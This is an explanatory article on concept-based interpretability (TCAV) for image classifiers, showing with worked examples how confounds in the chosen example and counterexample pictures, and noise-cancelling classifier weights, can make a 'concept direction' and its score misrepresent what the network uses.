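# Concept directions in neural networks: do they capture the concept or a confound in the examples?

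## How a concept direction and its sensitivity score are computed

Concept-based interpretability methods explain what a neural network does in words people already use, such as "stripes" or "polyp", instead of in pixels or the network's internal numbers. In one influential version, researchers represent a concept as a direction in the space of those internal numbers and measure how the network's output changes along it. They find the direction by comparing inputs that show the concept with inputs that do not, then name it after the concept on the assumption that it represents that concept. But photographs of striped things may also differ from other photographs in background, colour or camera, and the direction can reflect any of these differences.

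### From examples to a direction

An image classifier passes a picture's pixel values through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the numbers it receives, and the last layer produces one number for each class, called a logit. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. Training adjusts the weights in these layers until the predictions are mostly right, and the weights stay fixed after that.

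An input's activations at a layer are the numbers the layer computes for that input. If the layer computes *m* numbers, each picture becomes a point in *m*-dimensional space. A late layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, computes about 100,000 numbers, too many for anyone to interpret one at a time. Saliency maps avoid the need to interpret activations by marking the pixels that most affect the output. But as Schnoor, Said and colleagues point out in *α-TCAV* (2026), such a map shows where in the picture the effect lies but not what matters there.

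Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed defining a concept by examples. Their procedure, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), works on a trained network without retraining it, and the concept need not be one of the network's classes or a label in its training data.

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. She gathers concept examples, such as photographs of striped things, and counterexamples, which are often random photographs. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from a search engine to test which concepts mattered for the class "dumbbell". The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer, which gives her two groups of points.

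She then fits a linear classifier to the two clouds. The classifier has a weight vector $v$ and an offset $b$, and the fitting procedure chooses them so that, as far as possible, an input with activations $a$ satisfies

$$v \cdot a + b > 0 \ \text{ if it is a concept example}, \qquad v \cdot a + b < 0 \ \text{ if it is a counterexample.}$$

The points where $v \cdot a + b = 0$ form a flat boundary between the clouds. The vector $v$ is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the striped side. Scaled to length one, $v$ is the concept direction, which Kim and colleagues call a concept activation vector (CAV). From here on the analyst uses only $v$, not the photographs that produced it. The analyst labels $v$ "stripes", but it reflects whatever separated the two clouds, which may include other features.

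### From a direction to a score

Sensitivity is the rate at which the output for a class changes when an input's activations move along the concept direction. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of input $x$ at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, from layer $l$ up to the logit of class $k$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ at input $x$ is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon v\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v .$$

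For a zebra photograph, the sensitivity is the change in the zebra logit when the activations shift a tiny distance towards "stripes", divided by that distance. Software can compute this without shifting the activations. It uses one backward pass through the network to compute the gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$, which lists how fast the logit changes with each activation, then takes the gradient's dot product with $v$. A sensitivity of 0.3 means that a small step of length $\epsilon$ towards "stripes" raises the zebra logit by about $0.3\epsilon$. Because the sensitivity only describes small steps from the photograph's original activations, an analyst cannot infer from it what the network would output if someone painted the zebra brown.

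One photograph says little about a class, so the last step is to count. Let $X_k$ be a set of inputs belonging to class $k$, here a pile of zebra photographs. The TCAV score is the share of them with positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|} .$$

The score depends only on the sign of each photograph's sensitivity. If four zebra photographs have sensitivities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and −0.2, three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75. If all four instead have a sensitivity of 0.001, the score is 1.0, although the average sensitivity is about sixty times smaller. A score of 1.0 therefore means that the effect is consistent, but it may still be too small to matter. If a small disturbance changed those four values to −0.001, the score would drop to 0.

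Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that includes the size of the sensitivities, and Schnoor and colleagues show why this can help. The direction comes from a finite sample of pictures, so it varies slightly from one sample to the next. More pictures reduce this variation, but when a concept's true influence is zero, the sign is still equally likely to be positive or negative however many pictures the analyst adds. Instead of counting each sensitivity as 0 or 1 according to its sign, Schnoor and colleagues give it a graded value, which is about 0.5 when the sensitivity is close to zero. The four values of 0.001 would then score near 0.5, unless the analyst had estimated the direction precisely enough to tell 0.001 from zero.

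A score of 0.5 means the direction has no consistent influence, since a direction unrelated to the class should raise the logit about as often as it lowers it. A concept that plainly belongs to a class can score well below 1. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) scored the concept "dog" against all 1,000 ResNet50 classes. A step in the dog direction raised the output for dog breeds about 70% of the time, and for most other classes about 50% of the time.

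Kim and colleagues applied the procedure to two widely used image classifiers, keeping only directions whose scores consistently differed from 0.5 across many repeated fits. By this measure, stripes were important for zebras and red for fire engines. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had set out to teach the network that link.

### Three claims behind one number

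When someone reports that a network has a high score for stripes on the class zebra, readers tend to take away three things:

- Stripes can be read from the layer. Its activations contain enough information to tell striped pictures from unstriped ones.
- The direction stands for stripes and for nothing else.
- The network uses stripes when it decides whether a picture shows a zebra.

Researchers usually test whether stripes can be read from the layer by measuring the linear classifier's accuracy on pictures it did not train on. A linear classifier trained on activations to test whether a property can be read from them is called a linear probe. Researchers also use probes on language models, for instance to test whether a sentence's length or tense can be read from its activations. A probe is a separate model, fitted after the original network is trained, and Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023)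 warn in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that it may pick up a correlation in the activations that the original network never uses.

The sensitivity score is the usual evidence that the network uses stripes. Schnoor and colleagues describe using accuracy to test whether the network encodes a concept and sensitivity to test whether the network uses it.

No step of the procedure tests the remaining claim, that the direction stands for stripes alone. The other two pieces of evidence depend on this claim, because both concern the vector $v$ and tell us about stripes only if $v$ represents stripes. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) state explicitly in *Explaining Explainability* that labeling a direction "striped" assumes the label is a complete and accurate description of what the vector encodes. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2026) are similarly careful in *A framework for causal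 concept-based model explanations*, writing only that people often interpret the classifier's coefficients as the concept's direction.

To check what their directions responded to, Kim and colleagues ranked pictures by how closely the activations lined up with a direction. For a direction made from photographs of chief executives, the top-ranked pictures of stripes were pinstripes. They offered this as a sign that the directions matched their concepts, and also as a way to reveal biases in the examples. The second reading seems more important here, because a "CEO" direction that responds to suit fabric is partly a direction for clothing.

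### How a confound gets into the score

A confound is a property other than the concept that differs systematically between the concept examples and the counterexamples. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, the first measuring how much striping a picture contains and the second how much grass. The analyst's striped pictures all show animals standing on grass, and her counterexamples are unstriped objects photographed indoors. The concept examples then sit at (1, 1) and the counterexamples at (0, 0). The classifier that leaves the widest margin between them draws its boundary halfway. The normal to that boundary, scaled to length one, is about (0.71, 0.71), so the "stripes" direction gives grass as much weight as stripes.

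Now suppose that the network recognises zebras by grass alone, with a zebra logit equal to 0.4 times the second number. The gradient is (0, 0.4) for every picture, so every zebra photograph has sensitivity

$$0.71 \times 0 + 0.71 \times 0.4 \approx 0.28,$$

and the TCAV score for "stripes" is 1.0. Stripes can indeed be read from this layer, since the first number is nothing but stripes. The direction does not stand for stripes alone, and the network makes no use of stripes whatever. Had the analyst found the pure direction (1, 0), every sensitivity would have been zero and so would the score.

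The same arithmetic holds in 100,000 dimensions. A dot product is additive, so the sensitivity along a mixed direction is the weighted sum of the sensitivities along its parts, and the procedure labels that sum with the name of a single concept. High classifier accuracy does not reveal the mixture. The classifier in the example is right every time on new pictures of the same two kinds, and it would still be right every time if the layer held no information about stripes, because it could separate the pictures by grass alone.

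It is harder to say how often this happens with real photographs, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found evidence of it. For each of 148 object concepts, they trained a standard classifier on activations from ResNet50. They then collected pictures that did not contain the object but that the classifier wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier with these false positives in place of the concept examples. Although the second classifier had never seen a positive example of the concept, it identified the concept with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the standard classifier and 50% for guessing. The two classifiers' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated), higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Some of that overlap may reflect features of the concept itself, since a picture wrongly classified as a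 horse may well show something with four legs and a mane. But the directions for "car" also responded to road surface and vegetation, and those for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly to detect sky.

Networks outside toy examples also encode information in their layers that they don't use. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested a skin-cancer classifier on pictures into which they had inserted an artificial microscope-lens mark. The mark was not in the training data, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. Its early layers still encoded the mark because it was in the pictures, and later layers filtered it out. Linear probes and concept directions flagged the mark as important anyway. The probe's score rose as the researchers made the mark coincide more often with melanoma in the test pictures, even though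 the classifier did not change.

### What depends on the label

People act on these scores, especially in medicine. Diagnostic networks are prone to shortcuts, cues that predict the answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists documented cases, including networks that detect a collapsed lung from the chest drain a doctor has already inserted to treat it. Skin-cancer classifiers can rely on surgical skin markings or band-aids, and brain-disease classifiers on a patient's sex or the site that recruited them. According to Rane and colleagues, auditors currently screen for such cues with probes and concept directions before a model goes into use.

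People also use these scores as a reason to trust a model. *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) examines software that detects a form of heart failure from electrocardiograms. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the software, and the data came from a study designed to support regulatory approval in South Korea. The concept "left bundle branch block", a conduction fault that cardiologists associate with the disease, scored 0.984. The paper treats scores like this as evidence that the software reflects clinical reasoning and deserves trust, but that inference holds only if the direction represents the conduction fault. If the recordings with the fault also came from older patients than the counterexamples, or from different machines, the score could reflect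 age or equipment instead. *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that finds abnormalities in endoscopy images. The concept "polyp" scored 1 for abnormal images, and one of the five gastroenterologists consulted thought such scores useful for checking that a model attends to the right patterns.

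A wrong label can therefore lead an auditor to reject a sound classifier, for example if a direction called "ruler" actually tracks the size of the lesion beside the ruler. It can also lead the auditor to pass a classifier that relies on a dangerous shortcut, for example if a direction called "irregular border" actually tracks the ruler. The second mistake is probably harder to catch, because a pass is the result everyone hoped for. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect a confirmation bias of this kind across the field, in which researchers rarely question a direction whose name they chose in advance, though they do inspect directions that an algorithm found on its own because they have to work out what to call them.

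Confounded directions do even more harm when engineers use them to repair a model by suppressing whatever lies along the direction of a known shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that when the labels for the shortcut also correlate with genuine signs of the class, the direction mixes the two. Suppressing a direction that mixes "ruler" and "melanoma" removes part of the network's ability to recognise melanoma along with its response to the ruler.

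## How the choice of counterexamples changes what a direction means

A concept direction takes its name from the concept examples, but the analyst computes it from the difference between those examples and the counterexamples. If she changes only the counterexamples, she gets a different direction with the same name. In the earlier zebra example, using unstriped animals on grass as counterexamples would have kept grass out of the "stripes" direction.

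### A sum of frequency differences

The effect is easiest to calculate for a mean-difference direction, which is the mean activation of the concept examples minus the mean activation of the counterexamples. (Classifier weights follow the same arithmetic only loosely, because they also depend on how the activations vary within each set.)

Suppose that each property a picture can have, such as stripes or an outdoor setting, adds a fixed vector to the activations at a layer. Write $s_j$ for the vector that property $j$ adds and $s_0$ for the activations of a picture with none of the properties. Let $z_j(x)$ be 1 if picture $x$ has property $j$ and 0 if it does not. Then

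$$f_l(x) = s_0 + \sum_j z_j(x)\, s_j .$$

Averaging over the concept examples turns each $z_j$ into $p_j$, the share of concept examples that have property $j$. Averaging over the counterexamples turns it into $q_j$, the share of counterexamples that have it. When the analyst subtracts one mean from the other, $s_0$ cancels:

$$v = \sum_j p_j s_j - \sum_j q_j s_j = \sum_j d_j\, s_j, \qquad d_j = p_j - q_j .$$

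So each property's weight in the direction is its frequency among the concept examples minus its frequency among the counterexamples. If all the concept examples have stripes and no counterexample does, stripes get a weight of 1. Suppose 80% of the striped photographs show an outdoor scene. If 30% of the counterexamples do too, the outdoor setting gets a weight of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If 80% of the counterexamples are outdoor scenes, its weight is zero. If all of them are, its weight is −0.2, and the "stripes" direction points slightly towards indoor scenes.

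The same weights apply to the sensitivity, which is the gradient's dot product with $v$. Suppose that for every zebra photograph the gradient's dot product is −0.1 with the stripes vector and 0.4 with the outdoor vector, so stripes slightly lower the network's output for "zebra". With counterexamples that are 30% outdoors, the sensitivity is −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 for every photograph, and the TCAV score is 1. Changing only the counterexamples, to a set that is 80% outdoors, makes the sensitivity −0.1 and the score 0. Scaling $v$ to length one changes the size of these sensitivities but not their sign.

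The formula also shows which mistakes in collecting examples are harmless. Suppose a fraction $\beta$ of the concept examples are random pictures from the same source as the counterexamples. Then $p_j$ becomes $(1-\beta)p_j + \beta q_j$, and every weight shrinks by the same factor, $1-\beta$, so the direction gets shorter without turning. Martin (2019) tested something close to this in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a Cambridge master's dissertation on making TCAV more reliable. He added up to 50 random pictures to a training set of 34 striped ones, and the mean-difference direction stayed fairly close to the original. Some mistakes therefore do little harm, provided they are unrelated to any other property of the pictures. Consistently picking striped things photographed in sunlight would do more damage than including a few pictures without stripes.

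Negative weights may explain a result from Nicolson and colleagues, who used artificial pictures of coloured shapes. Their "red" direction was negatively similar to their "blue" and "green" directions, so it also encoded "not blue" and "not green". They suggest that the network has learned that a shape can have only one colour. But the counterexamples could produce some of this negative similarity even if the network had not learned that. If each picture shows a single shape, a third of the shapes are in each colour, and the counterexamples are a random selection, then blue gets a weight of 0 − 1/3 in the "red" direction, because no red shape is blue. Green gets the same weight. Even if the network represented the three colours by perpendicular vectors of equal length, the "red" and "blue" directions would have a cosine similarity of −0.5.

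Real networks are not perfectly additive. Stripes on grass may produce activations that differ from the sum of those produced by stripes and grass separately. We can treat such a combination as another property with its own vector, weighted by the difference in how often it appears in the two sets. This makes the sets harder to balance, because they can contain equal shares of animals and of outdoor scenes and still differ in how often an animal appears outdoors.

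### Random images, other concepts and pictures without the concept

Random images are the usual counterexamples because they require no labels and no thought about the concept. With them, $q_j$ is roughly the property's frequency in ordinary pictures, so the direction includes everything unusual about the concept examples, even the effects of how the analyst collected them, which can be large.

Martin found an example of this with stripes. His striped examples came from a texture database, and in many of them the stripes filled the whole frame. The resulting classifier put only 44 of 150 zebra photographs on the striped side of the boundary. He guessed that it had learned a narrow version of the concept, in which the texture fills the whole picture. A single texture filling the frame was common among the concept examples and presumably rare among the random photographs, so it could affect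 the direction almost as much as stripes did. Martin then added one zebra picture with stripes only in the middle to the striped examples. The retrained classifier put 136 of the 150 zebras on the striped side, and the TCAV score rose from 0.54 to 0.61. One unusual example can have a big effect on this type of classifier, so the size of the jump is probably not typical.

Random sets also differ by chance. If 30% of the pictures in the source are outdoors, a random set of 50 will usually contain between 17% and 43% outdoor scenes, and the outdoor weight in the "stripes" direction will vary between about 0.37 and 0.63. In Martin's tests, the choice of random pictures affected the score much more than the choice of striped training pictures. He scored stripes for zebras at a late layer of Inception v3, an image classifier, using ten different random sets. With 50 pictures in each set, the mean-difference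 scores averaged 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.085. With 500, the standard deviation halved to 0.042.

The average, however, stayed at 0.56. Larger random sets make the direction more repeatable but do not remove a confound. In the example, the outdoor weight settles at 0.5 as the set grows, so the analyst gets a precise estimate of a direction that still mixes the concept with outdoor settings.

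The second option is to use examples of other concepts as the counterexamples. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative concept activation vector. For stripes, they use pictures of dotted and meshed textures. Whatever all the textures have in common then cancels out. If all three sets consist of close-ups, "fills the frame" has a frequency near 1 in both the examples and the counterexamples, so its weight is near zero. This would remove the problem Martin ran into. Similarly, directions for "brown hair" and "black hair" overlap when each is found with random counterexamples, but contrasting brown-hair examples with black-hair ones cancels the hair and leaves the colour.

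In exchange, the other concepts enter the direction with negative weights. With equal numbers of dotted and meshed pictures, the "stripes" direction is

$$v = s_{\text{stripes}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\, s_{\text{dots}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\, s_{\text{mesh}} .$$

A positive sensitivity means that stripes favour the class more than dots and mesh do on average. A network that ignored stripes and treated dots as evidence against "zebra" would also get a score of 1. The scores that Kim and colleagues reported for stripes on zebras and red on fire engines are relative in this way. The scores for stripes are good evidence that stripes favour "zebra" more than the other textures tested do, which is a weaker claim than that the network relies on stripes. The weaker claim is enough for comparative questions, such as which of several diagnostic signs pushes a network most strongly towards a diagnosis.

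The third option is to use pictures from the same collection that an expert has labelled as lacking the concept. This comes closest to what most people mean when they ask what a concept adds. Both sets tend to share cameras, framing and subject matter, so those properties should have small weights in the direction. But the direction still includes properties that accompany the concept within the collection. If skin lesions with irregular streaks are also larger than lesions without them, lesion size remains part of the "irregular streaks" direction even if the labelling is careful. To remove it, the analyst would have to match the two sets on size, and she can only match on properties she has thought of and can measure.

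### Skin lesions with two sets of counterexamples

Nicolson and colleagues tried both random and "absent" counterexamples on a network that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions. Given one melanoma and one other lesion, the network scored the melanoma higher 91% of the time. For concepts, they used a public collection of lesion photographs in which experts had labelled features that dermatologists look for, such as streaks and blood vessels ("vascular structures"), as regular, irregular or absent. The researchers also labelled three likely confounds by hand: rulers, dark corners left by a circular lens opening, and black borders. For each concept, they took 70 pictures and fitted 30 directions, each with a different sample of counterexamples.

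With random counterexamples, the classifiers for the medical concepts reached 50–65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With "absent" counterexamples, they reached 60–75%. The classifiers for the confounds (rulers, dark corners and dark borders) reached 80–90%. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the confounds being simpler than the medical concepts.

That gap is a problem for the medical directions, because a property's contribution depends on the length of its vector as well as its weight. A modest imbalance in something the network represents strongly can therefore outweigh a concept it represents weakly. As an invented example, suppose the ruler vector has length 4 and the vector for irregular streaks has length 1. If rulers appear in 50% of the irregular-streak photographs and 20% of the counterexamples, they contribute 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to the "irregular streaks"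 direction, while the streaks contribute at most 1.

The "absent" counterexamples gave better accuracy but produced directions that looked wrong. The direction for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the direction for "irregular vascular structures" (cosine similarity 0.11) than to that of any other concept (zero or less), even though a doctor draws opposite conclusions from regular and irregular structures. Several other pairs of opposites were also more similar to each other than to any other concept. This pattern disappeared with random counterexamples.

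Nicolson and colleagues hypothesize that the opposites came out similar because they shared their counterexamples. The geometry supports this. Let $R$, $I$ and $A$ be the mean activations of the regular, irregular and absent pictures. The mean-difference directions $R - A$ and $I - A$ both contain the term $-A$. If the three means are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions are 60 degrees apart. Their cosine similarity is then 0.5, even though regular and irregular structures resemble each other no more than either resembles the absent pictures. "Regular streaks" has a different set of "absent" pictures, so it does not share this term. Random counterexamples come from the same source for every concept, so they don't make opposites more similar than other pairs of concepts.

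It is less clear what the shared term consists of. Some of it could be chance features of the particular "absent" pictures. But some of it is probably the presence of vascular structures, which are in all the regular and irregular pictures and none of the absent ones. A direction labelled "regular vascular structures" would then largely mean "has vascular structures". Using a different half of the "absent" pictures for each concept would help to tell these explanations apart, because the two directions would still share presence but not the chance features. An analyst who cares specifically about regularity could contrast regular with irregular pictures directly, which cancels presence.

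The TCAV scores did not reveal these problems. Irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would hope, and the scores were similar with either set of counterexamples. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of medical directions could produce meaningful scores, because the random counterexamples gave poor accuracy and the "absent" ones gave directions that did not seem to represent their concepts. Their experiment followed an earlier skin-cancer study by Yan and colleagues, but they could not tell which counterexamples that study had used. If the choice of counterexamples matters this much, a published concept direction is hard to interpret without a description of them.

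### One concept in two datasets

When an analyst takes examples from a ready-made dataset, how often each concept appears in them depends on that dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues measured how much this matters by finding directions for the same 32 concepts twice in the same network, once with labels from ADE20k and once with labels from Pascal. Both are standard datasets of everyday photographs, and the 32 concepts were reasonably common in the combined data. The network classifies pictures into 365 kinds of scene.

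The two directions for a concept were nearly unrelated. Their average cosine similarity was 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table. The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling", 0.006 for "bag" and −0.024 for "rock".

Poor classification by the directions cannot explain this. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how often each direction ranked a picture with the concept above a picture without it. The average was 92.0% in ADE20k and 88.1% in Pascal, and even "rock" reached 92.6% and 82.8%.

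Two nearly perpendicular directions can both identify a concept if each mostly reflects whatever accompanies the concept in its own dataset. Suppose the concept's vector has length 1, and the accompanying properties in each dataset add a vector of length 3, perpendicular to the concept's vector and to the one added in the other dataset. The cosine similarity of the two directions is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, close to the observed average. Confounds are only one possible explanation, because Ramaswamy and colleagues used classifier directions, and two classifiers in a space with many dimensions can differ for other reasons.

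We also can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference comes from the counterexamples, because switching datasets changed the concept examples too, so every $p_j$ and $q_j could change at once. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets are responsible, and note that dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. Dogs are therefore much more common in Pascal's counterexamples for "chair" or "rock", but they may also be more common in its pictures of chairs and rocks. Martin's experiments kept the striped pictures the same, so they are better evidence about the effect of counterexamples, although they cover far fewer concepts.

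Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues, in *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, show that concept scores can stay stable across patients and cameras when the concept directions are fixed. They trained 48 skin-lesion classifiers and compared concept scores across three datasets that differ in properties such as the imaging equipment. They combined the TCAV scores into summary scores between 0 and 1, and the median summary scores differed by only 0.022 on average from one dataset to another. They conclude that TCAV can be used across such datasets without extra effort. However, they varied only the class images, meaning the lesions whose sensitivities they counted. The pictures that defined the concepts always came from the same collection, the one Nicolson and colleagues had used, so each classifier had the same concept directions throughout. A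 confound in those directions would have carried over to all three datasets, so the stable scores don't show whether the directions represent the concepts.

Small deliberate changes to the pixels of the concept examples, or even random noise, can also alter the scores, as Brown and Kvinge showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found a further reason to expect mixed directions. People usually explain a class by its parts, assuming that the parts are simpler. For example, they might say that a network recognises a bathroom by detecting a toilet and a bathtub. To test this assumption, the researchers compared how well a linear model identified concepts with how well the scene classifier identified its classes. Their measure adjusts for how rare each concept or class is, and a perfect score is 100%. The median concept scored 7.6% and the median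 scene class 37.5%. In a dataset of birds, where the concepts are features such as wing colour and the classes are species, the medians were 2.3% and 65.9%. One standard method explained the class "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, by toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors. All five were harder to identify than the bathroom itself, and screen doors scored only 9.6%.

The comparison is slightly uneven, because the scene classifier was trained on those same scene classes, while a linear model learned the concepts from the features of a network trained for other categories. (Using features from a scene classifier made no significant difference.) But the same imbalance exists whenever someone explains a trained classifier. Training adjusts the weights until the network separates bathrooms from kitchens, but does not require it to separate screen doors from other doors. The vector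 for "bathroom" is therefore likely to be long and the vector for "screen door" short. If pictures with screen doors show bathrooms more often than the counterexamples do, the "screen door" direction may be mostly a bathroom direction, and it will then get a high score for the class "bathroom".

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes they explain, and taking examples from a dataset that resembles the network's training data. They acknowledge that this is hard to do because very few large datasets have concept labels. They also describe learnability as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right because the ruler in the skin-lesion experiment was easy to learn, and an easily learned concept can still have confounds.

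### Ranking pictures along a direction

An analyst can also check what a direction means by taking pictures she did not use to find it and ranking them along it. Kim and colleagues did this with a "CEO" direction, and pinstripes ranked highest. When they ranked pictures of neckties along a direction made from photographs of female models, the top three all showed women wearing neckties.

The pinstripes were informative because Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes. The concept itself could not explain the order of those pictures, so the order had to come from whatever else the direction contained. If they had ranked photographs of chief executives, the top pictures would probably have shown executives in suits, and a viewer would have seen nothing wrong.

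The outdoor example makes this concrete. Take the direction with a weight of 1 for stripes and 0.5 for outdoors, and suppose the two vectors are perpendicular and of length one. The four kinds of picture then have these dot products with the direction:

| Picture | Dot product with the "stripes" direction |
|---|---|
| Striped, outdoors | 1.5 |
| Striped, indoors | 1.0 |
| Unstriped, outdoors | 0.5 |
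| Unstriped, indoors | 0 |

If the pool contains enough striped outdoor pictures, they fill the top of the list and appear to confirm the label. A viewer checking for stripes has little reason to notice that these pictures also all show the outdoors. The evidence of a confound is further down the list, where unstriped outdoor pictures rank above unstriped indoor ones, but people rarely look there. An analyst would do better to remove all the striped pictures from the pool and see which of the remaining ones rank highest.

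Even then, she has to recognise what the pictures have in common. Pinstripes are easy to connect with executives, but few people would notice that the top twenty pictures came from the same model of camera. Martin warns that ranking is open to confirmation bias. In one of his own examples, he ranked zebra photographs along a direction for "banded", a texture related to stripes, and thought the order looked remarkably good, yet the TCAV score of "banded" for zebras at that layer was 0. He concluded that a direction can hold meaningful information even when its score is 0. That may be true, but the example also shows that a convincing list of pictures is weak evidence of how the network uses the direction.

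Kim and colleagues used a second visual check, in which software starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels so that the activations line up better with the direction. They considered the resulting patterns recognisable for knitted textures, corgis and huskies. The method doesn't depend on a pool of pictures, so it could in principle reveal a confound that no available picture isolates. But the images are dreamlike swirls that viewers can interpret in many ways. Martin made similar images for stripes and remarked that people are easily persuaded that a direction has captured stripes once they see something roughly stripy.

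## Why a linear classifier can point away from the concept

Suppose stripes are the only property more common in one of the analyst's two sets of pictures than in the other. Every other property then has a weight of zero in the mean-difference direction. But analysts often take the direction from a linear classifier's weights instead, and that direction can give nonzero weight to properties that are equally common in both sets. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original TCAV software by default uses a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the sets.

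Training adjusts a classifier's weights to separate the sets as well as possible. An activation unrelated to stripes can help if it tracks some of the noise in the activations that respond to stripes. Training then gives it a weight that cancels this noise.

### Weights that cancel noise

Brain researchers ran into this problem before neural network researchers did. They often train a classifier to distinguish two mental states from electrode readings, then treat the electrodes with large weights as the ones nearest the relevant brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed why this can be wrong. Suppose one electrode records the brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly,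 so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The weights are equally large even though the signal never reaches the second electrode, so a surgeon who used them to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter, because the weights extract the signal from the readings. They call the signal's strength at each electrode a pattern, which here is (1, 0).

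The same distinction applies to activations. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the mean activations of the concept examples and the counterexamples. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies within a set and how the activations vary together. The two directions are then

$$v_{\text{classifier}} \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-), \qquad v_{\text{mean}} = \mu_+ - \mu_- .$$

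The classifier formula is for linear discriminant analysis, which separates the sets as well as any method can if both form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance. It comes from looking for the direction $v$ along which the gap between the two means is largest relative to the spread within each set, that is, from maximising

$$\frac{\big(v \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-)\big)^2}{v^\top \Sigma\, v} .$$

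The mean difference makes the gap large but does not account for the spread. If all activations vary equally and independently, the spread is the same in every direction and the two formulas give the same direction.

Other linear classifiers don't follow the formula exactly, but they have the same tendency. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) applied Haufe and colleagues' argument to concept directions. For a simple two-dimensional case, they proved that logistic regression and support vector machines also favour a direction that leans away from the noise, rather than the true concept direction.

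Haufe and colleagues also measured the size of the effect in a simulation with 64 sensors. The signal made up 10% of the data, a strong distractor 60% and random noise the rest. Across 100 simulated datasets, an ordinary classifier's weights had a correlation of only 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. The classifier put large weights on a corner of the sensor grid that the signal never reached, and these weights were consistent enough that they would have passed a significance test.

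They proposed recovering the pattern from a trained classifier by multiplying its weights by the covariance matrix of the data. For linear discriminant analysis, this undoes the $\Sigma^{-1}$ and leaves the mean difference. In the simulation, the converted weights had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern. Brain researchers still use the conversion, for example in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

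### How a score goes from 1 to 0

Take a layer with two numbers. Stripes raise the first number by 1 and leave the second alone. Brightness lowers the first number and raises the second by the same amount. Brightness varies from photograph to photograph, but in the same way in both sets, so it is not a confound. Each number also has some noise of its own. If brightness and the two sources of noise each have a variance of 1, then

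$$\mu_+ - \mu_- = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The mean difference is (1, 0), which is exactly the change that stripes produce. Multiplying it by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives (2/3, 1/3), so the classifier direction is (2, 1), about 27 degrees away from the mean difference. The classifier uses the second number as a rough measure of brightness. Bright pictures have a lower first number, and adding half of the second number partly corrects for this.

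This improves the classification only slightly. With normally distributed noise and sets of equal size, a classifier using the direction (1, 0) would be right 64% of the time, and one using (2, 1) would be right 66%.

The effect on the TCAV score can be much larger. Suppose the network also has a class "badger", and that the gradient of its output is (1, −3) for every badger photograph. Stripes raise the output, while brightness lowers it sharply, perhaps because most badger photographs are taken at night. The two sensitivities, before scaling the directions to length one, are

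$$(1, -3)\cdot(1, 0) = 1, \qquad (1, -3)\cdot(2, 1) = -1 .$$

So the TCAV score for "stripes" is 1 with the mean difference and 0 with the classifier direction. The classifier direction, (2, 1), is the sum of three steps of stripes, (1, 0), and one step of brightness, (−1, 1). Each step of stripes raises the badger output by 1 and the step of brightness lowers it by 4, so moving along (2, 1) lowers the output by 1. More photographs would not help, because the calculation already uses the exact means and covariance.

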